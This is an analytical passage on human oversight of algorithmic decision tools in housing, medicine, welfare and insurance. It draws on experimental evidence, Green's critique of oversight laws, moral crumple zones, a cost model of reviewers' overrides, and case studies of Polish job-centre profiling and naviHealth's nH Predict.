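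In one of those experiments, for example, people alone were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

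The same team has since built an automated successor, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI help again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. People also checked only a small amount of the agents' work. Still, there is no sign in the newer studies that generative AI has removed the shortfall.

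A study of dermatologists can show where the losses arise. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI assistant's answer with citations. We can also use the published counts to calculate how the physicians would have done if they had always followed the assistant, or had always chosen correctly between its answer and their own.

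| Way of deciding | Right answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians after seeing the assistant's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| Always following the assistant | 644 | 87.5% |
| Always choosing the right answer when either had it | 692 | 94.0% |

In 219 of the decisions, either the physician or the assistant was right at first, but not both. The physicians resisted nearly two-thirds of the wrong advice that contradicted a right answer of their own. Even so, they ended up with the right answer in only 141 of the 219, whereas following the assistant every time would have given 171. The assistant also ran on a fairly weak model, Llama 4 Scout. A version running on GPT-5 was right 93% of the time on a larger set of similar questions.

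Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, used a stronger assistant and a more open task. They asked 101 American generalist physicians to write treatment plans for cases that doctors had referred to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but they still scored below those of leading models working alone, often because the physicians left out good suggestions the assistant had made. If the physicians had added all its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the assistant as they had used it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises another randomised trial from 2026, in which doctors working with AI again did better than doctors with conventional resources but not demonstrably better than the AI alone.

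Both groups of physicians worked from written cases and could not examine a patient or ask a question, so they had little chance to learn a fact the system lacked. Access to such facts is the housing officer's main advantage in the calculation above. The experiments are therefore good evidence against overriding a stronger system on the same information, but much weaker evidence against overrides by an officer who has just interviewed the applicant.

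However, even if people and an AI know different things, that does not guarantee a good choice between their answers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people were right on 62.5% of questions and an AI on 65.3%, and the groups and the AI made different mistakes. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to about 78%, but the selection methods that the researchers tried were overall only slightly more accurate than the better source alone.

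Practice with feedback may help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 of the 74 had told participants the correct answers. When participants received both those answers and the AI's explanations, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone, though the estimate was uncertain. When participants received only the explanations, the pair clearly did worse than the better of the two. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Even if feedback does help, a housing officer may seldom find out which refusals were wrong.

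### Whom the average leaves out

A tool that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases may still do badly for some groups of people. Suppose 100 of the applicants need an interpreter, and the tool gets 60 of their cases right while the officer gets 80 right. The tool then gets 840 of the other 900 right. Following the tool in every case still gives more correct answers than the officer's total of 800, but using the officer's answers for the 100 would raise the total from 900 to 920. Raz's theory handles this case well because it holds that a directive binds only those who do better by following it, and only on the matters where they do. On that reasoning, the officer should not defer to the tool about applicants who need an interpreter.

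Reviewers who are free to refuse may not protect the group. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that after Kentucky introduced a risk tool to reform bail, judges ignored its recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and racial disparities in release grew. It also notes that human discretion has corrected algorithmic bias elsewhere. A council would need to compare its officers with the tool separately for each group, and collecting enough cases for a small group may take years.

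A more basic problem is what "right" means. The dermatology questions had an answer key, and the bail study could count missed court dates and arrests. Nothing that happens later shows whether a housing applicant was legally vulnerable, so a supplier may measure accuracy by how often the tool agrees with past decisions. Suppose earlier officers had compared applicants with people already sleeping rough, a harsher test than the one in *Hotak*. A tool that matched 900 of their 1,000 decisions would reproduce their legal mistake, and an officer who applied the law properly would look unreliable. The argument for deference works only if "right" means what a careful assessor applying the current law would decide.

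An applicant may also feel that the council owes her a decision by a person, whatever the error rates. Raz accepts that it is sometimes more important for people to act on their own understanding than to act well. For example, a team of government psychologists might direct a man to better friendships than he would choose himself, but he should still choose his own friends. This exception protects people's control over their own lives, whereas the officer is deciding about someone else's life and has no similar claim to make their own mistakes. So the applicant needs a separate argument that judgement by a person is valuable enough to her to justify some additional wrong refusals of other people.

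Criminal courts have given considerable weight to human judgement. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) recounts that the Indiana Supreme Court and the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* allowed judges to see risk scores on the understanding that the scores would not replace individual sentencing decisions. A judge who decided always to follow the score would give up the discretion both courts relied on, even if the score were more accurate.

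In the housing office, accuracy and the wish for a human hearing may conflict less than they seem to. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that people should make more individual decisions where the algorithm cannot readily get morally relevant information. An interview would let the officer discover such information. It would give the applicant a hearing that could change the result and help the officer find the 50 cases in which refusing the tool's advice does some good.

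### Deference as a policy

An officer might study the evidence, conclude that the tool is better, and resolve to follow it from then on. The question of whether the later refusals are the officer's own decisions resembles a dispute about political obedience. The anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff held that rational people must always act on their own moral assessment, so they may never do something simply because an authority told them to. Raz's defenders can reply that people can use their own judgement to decide when to suspend it. Someone who knows that they judge badly under pressure may sensibly commit in advance to following someone else's judgement.

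This reply seems right about the policy itself. The officer thought about it, could have chosen differently and should answer for it. But the officer has only decided to rely on a tool, and has not yet considered whether any particular applicant is vulnerable. If the officer always follows the tool, their judgement makes no difference in any individual case, and each approval is a rubber stamp. The minister in *Lavender* had also chosen his policy deliberately, and the court quashed his decision because the policy left him nothing to weigh.

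Deference by default can avoid this. An officer who checks every file for a reason to depart from the tool, and finds none in 950 of them, has made 950 judgements that could each have changed the result. But if the officer accepts the same exceptions in principle and never opens a file, they are following the strict policy in practice.

The policy also needs revisiting, because the relative reliability of people and the tool can change. In an experiment reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), unaided human raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy between two rounds, and AI assistance no longer gave them a significant benefit. A software update could instead improve the tool. An individual officer would struggle to notice either change, since they see only their own cases and cannot easily test the tool on files with known answers. The council can arrange such tests, so a well-founded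 policy of deference will usually have to come from the council.

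## The view that institutions, not individual reviewers, must provide control

A council, unlike any of its individual housing officers, can test the tool on old files before buying it, compare its results for different groups of applicants, and withdraw it if the results are bad. The last of the five positions is that control over decision support consists mainly of work like this. People who hold this view do not all want to remove the officer, but they object to treating the officer's presence as the safeguard.

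### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes the most developed argument for this position. For his 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he collected 41 laws, bills, court rulings, manuals and guidance documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stressed that staff keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

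Green first argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. Restrictions on solely automated decisions encourage the use of token reviewers. Staff with real discretion often reject good advice and accept bad advice. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The "meaningful" policies call for reviewers to understand the tool and weigh all the evidence, but Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and others in which automation bias persisted after training. He thinks the job itself is part of the problem. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than predicting for themselves.

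Green therefore concludes that these policies do harm, because they make flawed tools look safe and move the blame to junior staff. His clearest example is the Detroit police, who arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief said that the technology had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent human overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

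The first part of the argument has more evidence than the second. As an exception to the first part, Green notes that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by a child-welfare screening tool. He relies on cases for the second part. He does not measure how many agencies would have given up a tool if they could not have promised human oversight, and some might have used it with no reviewer at all.

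Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe how the MIDAS system at Michigan's unemployment agency flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who failed to reply. A later audit found that 93% of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of review. A claimant would still have preferred the reviewed process, but a process whose fraud findings are wrong 44% of the time is unfit for use. The state later settled a lawsuit by promising human involvement in every fraud finding, which would not by itself have reduced the error rate in reviewed cases.

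### Justifying a tool before anyone uses it

Green's remedy has two stages. First, the agency writes a report that justifies using the algorithm at all. Green would rule out some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the software is. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can make most or all of the decisions. If the decision needs a great deal of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

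The agency must also show that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. Green suggests running laboratory experiments, first with ordinary volunteers and then with practitioners, and continuing to monitor once the tool is in use, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the tool is used. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has used a similar process for surveillance technology since 2018, with a public meeting and a city council vote.

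In a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) makes a similar recommendation for the EU's AI Act: nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or adds to it.

Deciding whether someone is "vulnerable" takes a lot of discretion, so under Green's scheme housing officers would decide by default and the council would have to prove that the tool helps. Suppose officers alone are right in 800 of 1,000 cases and the tool alone in 900, as before, and that officers using the tool in a trial are right in 860. The officers get 60 more cases right with the tool than without it, but 40 fewer than the tool gets right alone. The council therefore could not honestly describe the officers as a safeguard against the tool's mistakes, and would have to justify their role on other grounds, such as the applicant's interest in a hearing.

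The trial also needs correct answers for comparison. If the council's own managers supply them, the trial has the same problem as a test against past decisions. Public review might expose the managers' habitual mistakes, if someone outside the council knows enough housing law to notice them.

### What the person is there to do

A trial can show whether reviewers succeed only if the council has said what they are meant to achieve. Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers who require a "human in the loop" rarely say what that person is meant to do. They identify nine possible roles, and one person may have several at once. They discuss the powers needed for only some of these roles, so parts of the right-hand column below are inferences from their descriptions.

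| Role | What the person is there to do | Power to change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and results that do not suit the individual case | Needed |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Needed in an emergency |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Not needed, but insight into the system is |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as a person | Disputed |
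| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Needed if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risks | Not needed |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Not needed |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | Not needed |
| Interface | Pass information between the system and its users | Not needed |

People disagree about what the dignitary role requires. Some think a human presence is respectful in itself. Others think the person must do something useful, such as listening to applicants explain their circumstances or letting them contest the decision.

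Accountability can also mean two things. Crootof and colleagues accept that others may legitimately hold a reviewer responsible if the reviewer has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. But an organisation may only want somebody to absorb the blame, which Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge". A named employee with no power may be enough for that. Giving the employee more power could even be inconvenient for the organisation, because a reviewer who can investigate the tool may find that the organisation's managers were at fault.

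A council's account of its officers' role can therefore be compared with the powers it gives them. If the council says officers are there to correct errors, but they cannot open the medical letters or change the answer, they must be there for some other reason. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals can also mislead, by defending their jobs with arguments about catching errors. Protecting jobs may be a good aim, but if more accurate software would serve the public better, lawmakers need to know whether they are funding error correction or job protection.

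Passengers sometimes think airline staff can correct a decision that the staff only pass on. Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, retells a story from the researcher Antonio Aloisi, who was on a waiting list for a flight because an algorithm had sold too many tickets. The staff gave the last two seats to the first two people on the list, without considering anyone's circumstances, because the procedure left them almost no choice. Aloisi adds that the rules put isolated individuals like these at the end of the process and leave out collective actors. He argues that regulators find this convenient because an auditor can easily check that a person is present, while showing that a system does not discriminate is much harder.

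### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) gave this mismatch between blame and control its best-known name. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, though they had limited control over it. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

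One of her cases is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A relief valve opened to release pressure and jammed open, letting cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the accident was "Blamed Primarily on Human Error". But engineers had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

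Similarly, a housing officer whose software leaves a hospital admission out of its summary makes the wrong decision under conditions that someone else created.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. She also doesn't think that operators always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. The publicity came nearly two years after the first overdose, so investigators had already found the software fault. This suggests that prompt, independent investigation can protect operators, and an institution can arrange for it before anything goes wrong.

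Elish's operators had working controls, whereas Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, discusses "quasi-automation", in which a person serves as a basic rubber stamp in an otherwise fully automated system. He gives the example of police who search air passengers at the border. Software combines booking records with other data, such as social media posts, and estimates the probability that each passenger belongs to a criminal group. Officers set the probability above which they check someone, and in theory they may ignore the result.

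Wagner doubts that they do. The EU's border agency has said that a guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and Wagner thinks officers probably don't get much longer to assess the software's output. He also reports that police use the searches to calibrate the system, which gives them a reason to follow every lead. His evidence for this case is thin, because the 12 seconds refer to ordinary border checks and he relies partly on conversations with people who know the field. But he describes a real legal difficulty. It may be unclear whether an officer is allowed to ignore such a tip, and an officer who carries out a search without grounds may have to answer for it.

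Wagner objects that the law tends to regulate either the human or the machine, and so misses arrangements that combine them. European regulators have since tried to close part of this gap by refusing to count token human involvement. The EU institutions' data protection supervisor also warns against adding a person to deflect accountability for a system's decisions (EDPS, 2025). *Humans Outside the Loop* makes the more drastic proposal of shifting legal liability from the people who use AI products to those who make the choices behind those products. That would give suppliers a stronger motive to fix faults, although an officer who ignored an obvious mistake should presumably still bear some responsibility.

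### Whether professionals correct a biased recommendation

In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

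The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Its users could see how much each characteristic had contributed to the grade, and the researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

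The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI did not, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias over nationality.

These professionals ignored much of the AI's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Their own preferences for particular kinds of applicant affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one. But the AI's bias still influenced their decisions enough to change who got the job or the loan.

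The professionals earned money for picking people who performed well, and nothing for treating applicants equally. The generic models were also more accurate than the fair ones, at about 91% against 85%. The experiment is good evidence that a warning and an explanation do not stop people from passing on a machine's bias, but these incentives make it weaker evidence about reviewers whose employer has asked them to look for discrimination and rewards them for finding it.

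Employers seem to strongly influence how people oversee AI. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the participants said they represented their company's perspective, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but they are plausible in people who want to keep their jobs.

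Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that organisations should stop relying on individuals for oversight and build systems that monitor overrides and outcomes. The interviews support this, because a company that changes its norms might change many decisions at once. They also suggest that leaving control to institutions can be dangerous. If a bank profits from turning away a certain group and its staff will not challenge it, the bank's control over its lending causes the discrimination.

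### Planning for people who fail

Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) starts from this danger. Laux takes from democratic theory the idea that institutions should expect the people in them to fail and be designed to limit the damage. According to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Laux shifts attention from the reviewer to the surrounding institution, whose competence, information, incentives and capacity determine whether oversight is substantive or ceremonial. In the housing office, a second officer might recheck some of the refusals, with neither officer reporting to the manager responsible for saving flats. Because this distrust applies to managers as much as to officers, it is a better answer to the biased bank than monitoring by the bank alone.

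Isabella Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, has a different worry, that AI may weaken the relationships through which reviewers learn to judge well. She draws on research in fields as different as radiology and policing that treats expertise as something people produce in their dealings with one another. She argues that effective oversight depends on three sets of relationships: among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect.

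For example, a housing officer who is unsure about an applicant with an unusual illness might once have asked a colleague. If the system gives a confident score, the officer may no longer feel the need to ask. The officer then decides with less knowledge, and the colleague never hears about the illness. Banks adds that, in one study, leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, so staff who consult a chatbot may also become less used to disagreement.

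This plausibly explains how a skilled office could gradually lose its ability to catch mistakes without any change to its formal rules. It would also explain why training one officer at a time may achieve little. But Banks's opinion piece mostly makes predictions. Nobody has yet shown that offices catch more of a tool's errors when their staff talk to each other more, though a council could test this by comparing its own teams.

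### The affected person's own choice

Nearly all of this debate concerns the people who work for the council. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who operates the system and neglects whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit uses "opting" to mean facing a life-changing and often irreversible decision as one's own, and "drifting" to mean entering a new life through inertia or circumstance. Ji argues that AI can make drifting look like opting. Suppose the council's system lists a private flat in a town 100 miles away as a homeless applicant's "realistic pathway", and she accepts. She has formally made a choice, but the system had already determined what counted as realistic, and she may never have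 had a chance to say that her sister, who looks after her child, lives nearby. Even an officer who assessed her vulnerability perfectly would not have corrected this.

Ji argues that letting people appeal only partly helps, because an appeal usually starts from a goal the system has already defined. The applicant can argue that she is "vulnerable", but not that the council should have asked about something else. Ji's main examples concern careers and ambitions, where people are still working out what they want, and the argument seems weaker when someone needs a bed tonight. It does show that applicants could have no power even if the council gave its officers every power.

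Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, makes the same point in a more practical form. He would count telling people about a tool's use, giving them reasons, letting them challenge decisions and providing redress as parts of the system, alongside monitoring and technical intervention. People cannot challenge a tool's role in a decision unless they know the council used one.

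Green warns, however, that a right to ask for human review afterwards puts the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right. An applicant sleeping in a car, for example, would probably benefit more if, before the council decides, she could see and correct the facts the tool relied on.

Adam-Prassl (2026) goes furthest. *The Right to a Human Decision* examines the reasons for having such a right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right has failed on all of them. He still wants the law to foster human agency, but by means that do not depend only on a human in the loop. Such means could support the applicant's agency as well as the officer's, and some could involve no reviewer.

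### Who answers for the unusual case

Defenders of individual review can accept most of this and still object that general rules don't settle every case. A council can decide in advance that the tool is accurate enough, which groups it serves badly and when to withdraw it. Somebody must still decide what to do about an applicant whose circumstances nobody foresaw, and explain that decision to him.

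Crootof and colleagues give a medical example. Software that estimates a treatment's risk may assume that doctors can give the patient a blood transfusion. This is usually reasonable, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. Tests on thousands of patients might show excellent average results without revealing the problem, which a doctor who knows the patient can see at once. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, likewise concluded from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

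Defenders of individual review can also argue that officials owe each applicant a live judgement. A review in the legal journal Jotwell, citing the *Morgan* ruling, holds that powerful bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand, from human experience, what losing a benefit or going to prison is like. A committee that approved the software two years ago cannot give the applicant such a hearing, however carefully it worked.

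Institutions may also learn the wrong lesson from their own failures. In 2017 the American destroyer *John McCain* collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. Crootof and colleagues recount that the crew had lost track of which station was steering, partly because the navigation system displayed this in very small type. The Navy blamed the captain, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. It agreed to replace the touchscreens with physical controls only after surveying its crews, who knew something about the system that the Navy had missed.

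Green is closer to these defenders than his criticism suggests. He says governments should not simply remove human oversight, and he accepts that decisions about individuals sometimes require ethical and contextual judgement. He disagrees with them mostly about the burden of proof. They tend to assume that a reviewer will recognise the unusual case, but he wants evidence of this, because people who use algorithms tend to give more weight to the factors the algorithm highlights.

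He seems right to ask for it, since the earlier example, in which review raised the number of right decisions from 900 to 925, depended on an officer who could pick out 50 particular cases. But his own scheme also needs such an officer wherever a decision calls for discretion. The council can choose and test that person and take responsibility for giving them a workable job, but it cannot decide beforehand what they should do when an applicant tells them something no one had thought to ask about.

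## Authority to refuse and the cost of using it

Suppose an applicant tells the housing officer that the neighbour who looks after him is moving away on Friday. The tool recommends "not vulnerable", but the officer now thinks that is wrong. Whether the officer rejects the recommendation depends partly on what the council allows and partly on what the officer expects to suffer for rejecting it.

Regulators mostly ask whether a reviewer has the "authority" to change a decision, but the standing to do so has at least four parts: the legal power to decide, recognised competence, permission to depart from the recommendation, and protection for doing so in good faith. An organisation can grant some of these and withhold the rest.

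### Four parts of standing

An officer has legal power if their decision binds the council. An experienced officer whose manager signs every letter lacks this power, however much the manager respects their opinion. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of Ofqual, the British exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how it applied the algorithm.

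Competence counts towards standing only if other people recognise it. An officer with full signing powers and ten years' experience may still work for a manager who takes every disagreement about a medical letter as proof that the officer misunderstands the software. The EDPS observes that reviewers themselves may feel too poorly qualified to challenge a system that handles complex or specialised data, even where human judgement is necessary.

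Legal power comes from a statute or a formal delegation, but permission usually comes from managers. A council can therefore delegate the housing decision to a competent officer and then email staff telling them not to depart from the tool's output.

The last part is protection after an honest mistake. If the officer accepts the man whose neighbour is leaving, and it turns out that his brother had offered him a room, the error may appear in the officer's next appraisal. An officer who makes a similar mistake by following the tool can point to the recommendation. The EDPS also says that reviewers may hold back from overriding a recommendation because they fear what could happen to them if it later proves correct.

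A footnote in the EDPS paper defines a human operator as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system, but several people in the paper's examples would not meet this definition.

### When a refusal pays

The cost of refusing can be put into a simple model. Let *p* be the probability, in the reviewer's own estimation, that the recommendation is wrong. Let *a* be the personal cost to the reviewer of accepting a wrong recommendation, *b* the personal cost of overriding a correct one, and *k* the effort of overriding, which the reviewer bears either way. Accepting then has an expected cost of *pa*, and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*b* + *k*. A reviewer who wants only to keep their own costs down refuses if the first is larger, which means

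*p* > (*b* + *k*) / (*a* + *b*).

If both kinds of mistake cost the reviewer 1 and overriding takes no effort, the threshold is 0.5, and the reviewer refuses whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override instead costs 5 and the effort is 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.92. Once the effort *k* is as large as *a*, the cost of accepting a wrong recommendation, the threshold is at least 1, and even a reviewer who is certain that the recommendation is wrong gains nothing by refusing.

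To see how this affects applicants, suppose the housing office's tool makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, and the officer has doubts about 80 of the recommendations. The officer accurately estimates the chance of a mistake at 0.7 in 60 of these cases and at 0.95 in the other 20.

- With a threshold of 0.5, the officer overrides all 80, correcting 61 mistakes and making 19 new ones. The council issues 58 wrong decisions instead of 100.
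- With a threshold of 0.92, the officer overrides only the 20, correcting 19 mistakes and making one. The council issues 82 wrong decisions.
- With a threshold of 1, the officer overrides nothing and all 100 mistakes go out.

The officer knows exactly the same facts in all three versions.

Even a threshold of 0.5 may be too high for the applicant. If wrongly turning a sick person away is four times as bad as wrongly accepting someone, then by the same formula, leaving effort aside, the officer should reverse a refusal whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.2.

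The officer's personal threshold can be high even when nobody threatens them. A wrongly refused applicant may go away without the officer ever hearing of the mistake. If only one wrong acceptance in ten comes to light, the average value of *a* falls from 1 to 0.1. With *b* at 1 and no effort, the threshold is then about 0.91.

In the model, a penalty for mistaken overrides is part of *b*. It discourages refusal, but a reviewer who is sure enough will still refuse. A penalty for every override, right or wrong, belongs in *k* because it works like extra effort, and it can stop refusals altogether.

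Real reviewers don't calculate like this, and many care about the people whose files they read, which in effect raises *a*. I would use the model to work out whether a given rule makes reviewers more or less likely to refuse, not to predict how often they will.

### Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. The software scored 24 items, eight from existing records and the rest from answers a counsellor entered during an interview. Roughly a third of people received the third profile, for which most job centres had almost nothing to offer, and nobody could appeal against their profile.

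Counsellors had the power to change a profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites ministry figures showing that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, but that changes made up only 0.58% of all profiling cases. At that rate, the housing officer would override about six recommendations in 1,000 and could correct at most six of the tool's 100 mistakes.

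Counsellors had to type a justification, which the ministry could check, only if they changed a profile. The software also displayed a warning that they "should remember that all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account of the scheme's end, reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. The EDPS adds that local managers in some places discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

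These conditions match the model well. The typed justification raised *k*, the fear of supervisors raised *b*, and the lack of an appeal kept *a* low. But the low rate of changes does not by itself establish that costs were the reason, since counsellors who agreed with the software would also have changed very little. They seem to have had a low opinion of it, though. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, although this does not necessarily mean the profiles were incorrect.

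*How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, argues that research on why staff defer to software has focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the circumstances in which staff work. It identifies four kinds of influence on oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. This broader view is useful because a low override rate is not always due to automation bias. A counsellor may see that a profile is wrong and leave it alone to avoid trouble.

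*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes counsellors who were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and who worked around it without openly correcting it. They had plenty of discretion in the interview. For example, one question asked why a person found it hard to take up work, and the 22 possible answers did not include homelessness, so counsellors might enter "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Choosing a different answer needed no typed justification, so the model would predict that some disagreement would move there, where an auditor who counted only recorded overrides would miss it.

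The ministry had promoted profiling as an objective and uniform replacement for the subjective judgement of staff, while officially leaving the final decision to them. It never resolved this conflict. Poland's constitutional court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified the data the tool used, and the government then decided to end profiling by December 2019. The court based its ruling on how the rules had been made, not on whether counsellors could refuse.

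### A target of one per cent

The Polish warning made refusal uncomfortable. An American company reportedly went further and measured its staff by how closely they kept to a prediction.

naviHealth manages rehabilitation and nursing-home care for insurers that sell Medicare Advantage, a privately run form of the public health insurance that covers older and disabled Americans. Its software, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of 6 million others and estimates when that patient will be ready to leave. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. The target for 2022 had been 3%, according to Ars Technica.

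If a case manager had 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, and the target applied to the whole caseload, their stays could exceed the predictions by only 10 days in total. An association of nursing homes told a Senate inquiry about a patient for whom the algorithm predicted a stay of 13.2 days, but whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days past that. One such patient would use up the 10-day allowance unless others left early.

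Former employees told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Such a penalty belongs in *k* because it applies whether or not the case manager was wrong. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who had worked as a case manager, said the company fired her for failing to meet performance goals. Ars Technica reports that she had also fallen behind on paperwork, so the target may not have been the only reason.

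The company's case managers assembled the records and could recommend more care, but physician reviewers made the final decision. Ross and Herman report that the physicians deferred to the algorithm even when staff argued that a patient needed more time. When employees complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations, a supervisor told them that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Managers also asked whether employees who repeatedly tried to extend care needed retraining. That treats disagreement as a sign of incompetence, so employees who often refuse may no longer be taken seriously when they do.

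The mistakes harmed patients. The software predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying. She could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a judge found that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment, but by then she had spent her life savings. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the person who approved the cut-off suffered any comparable harm.

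naviHealth denies that the algorithm decides anything. It told STAT that the tool is a guide for families and care providers, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. A spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only". A senior clinical manager said that the company trains its physicians to read every document in a case, and that it was unaware of the complaints about the physician who did not.

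The company's denial and the internal documents could both be accurate, because the denial is about legal power, which the physicians had, while the target affected the consequences a case manager faced for asking for more days. Several former employees thought the algorithm was helpful and objected only to how the company applied it. The internal documents are strong evidence of the target, but the evidence of its effects is weaker because it comes largely from former staff, most of them anonymous.

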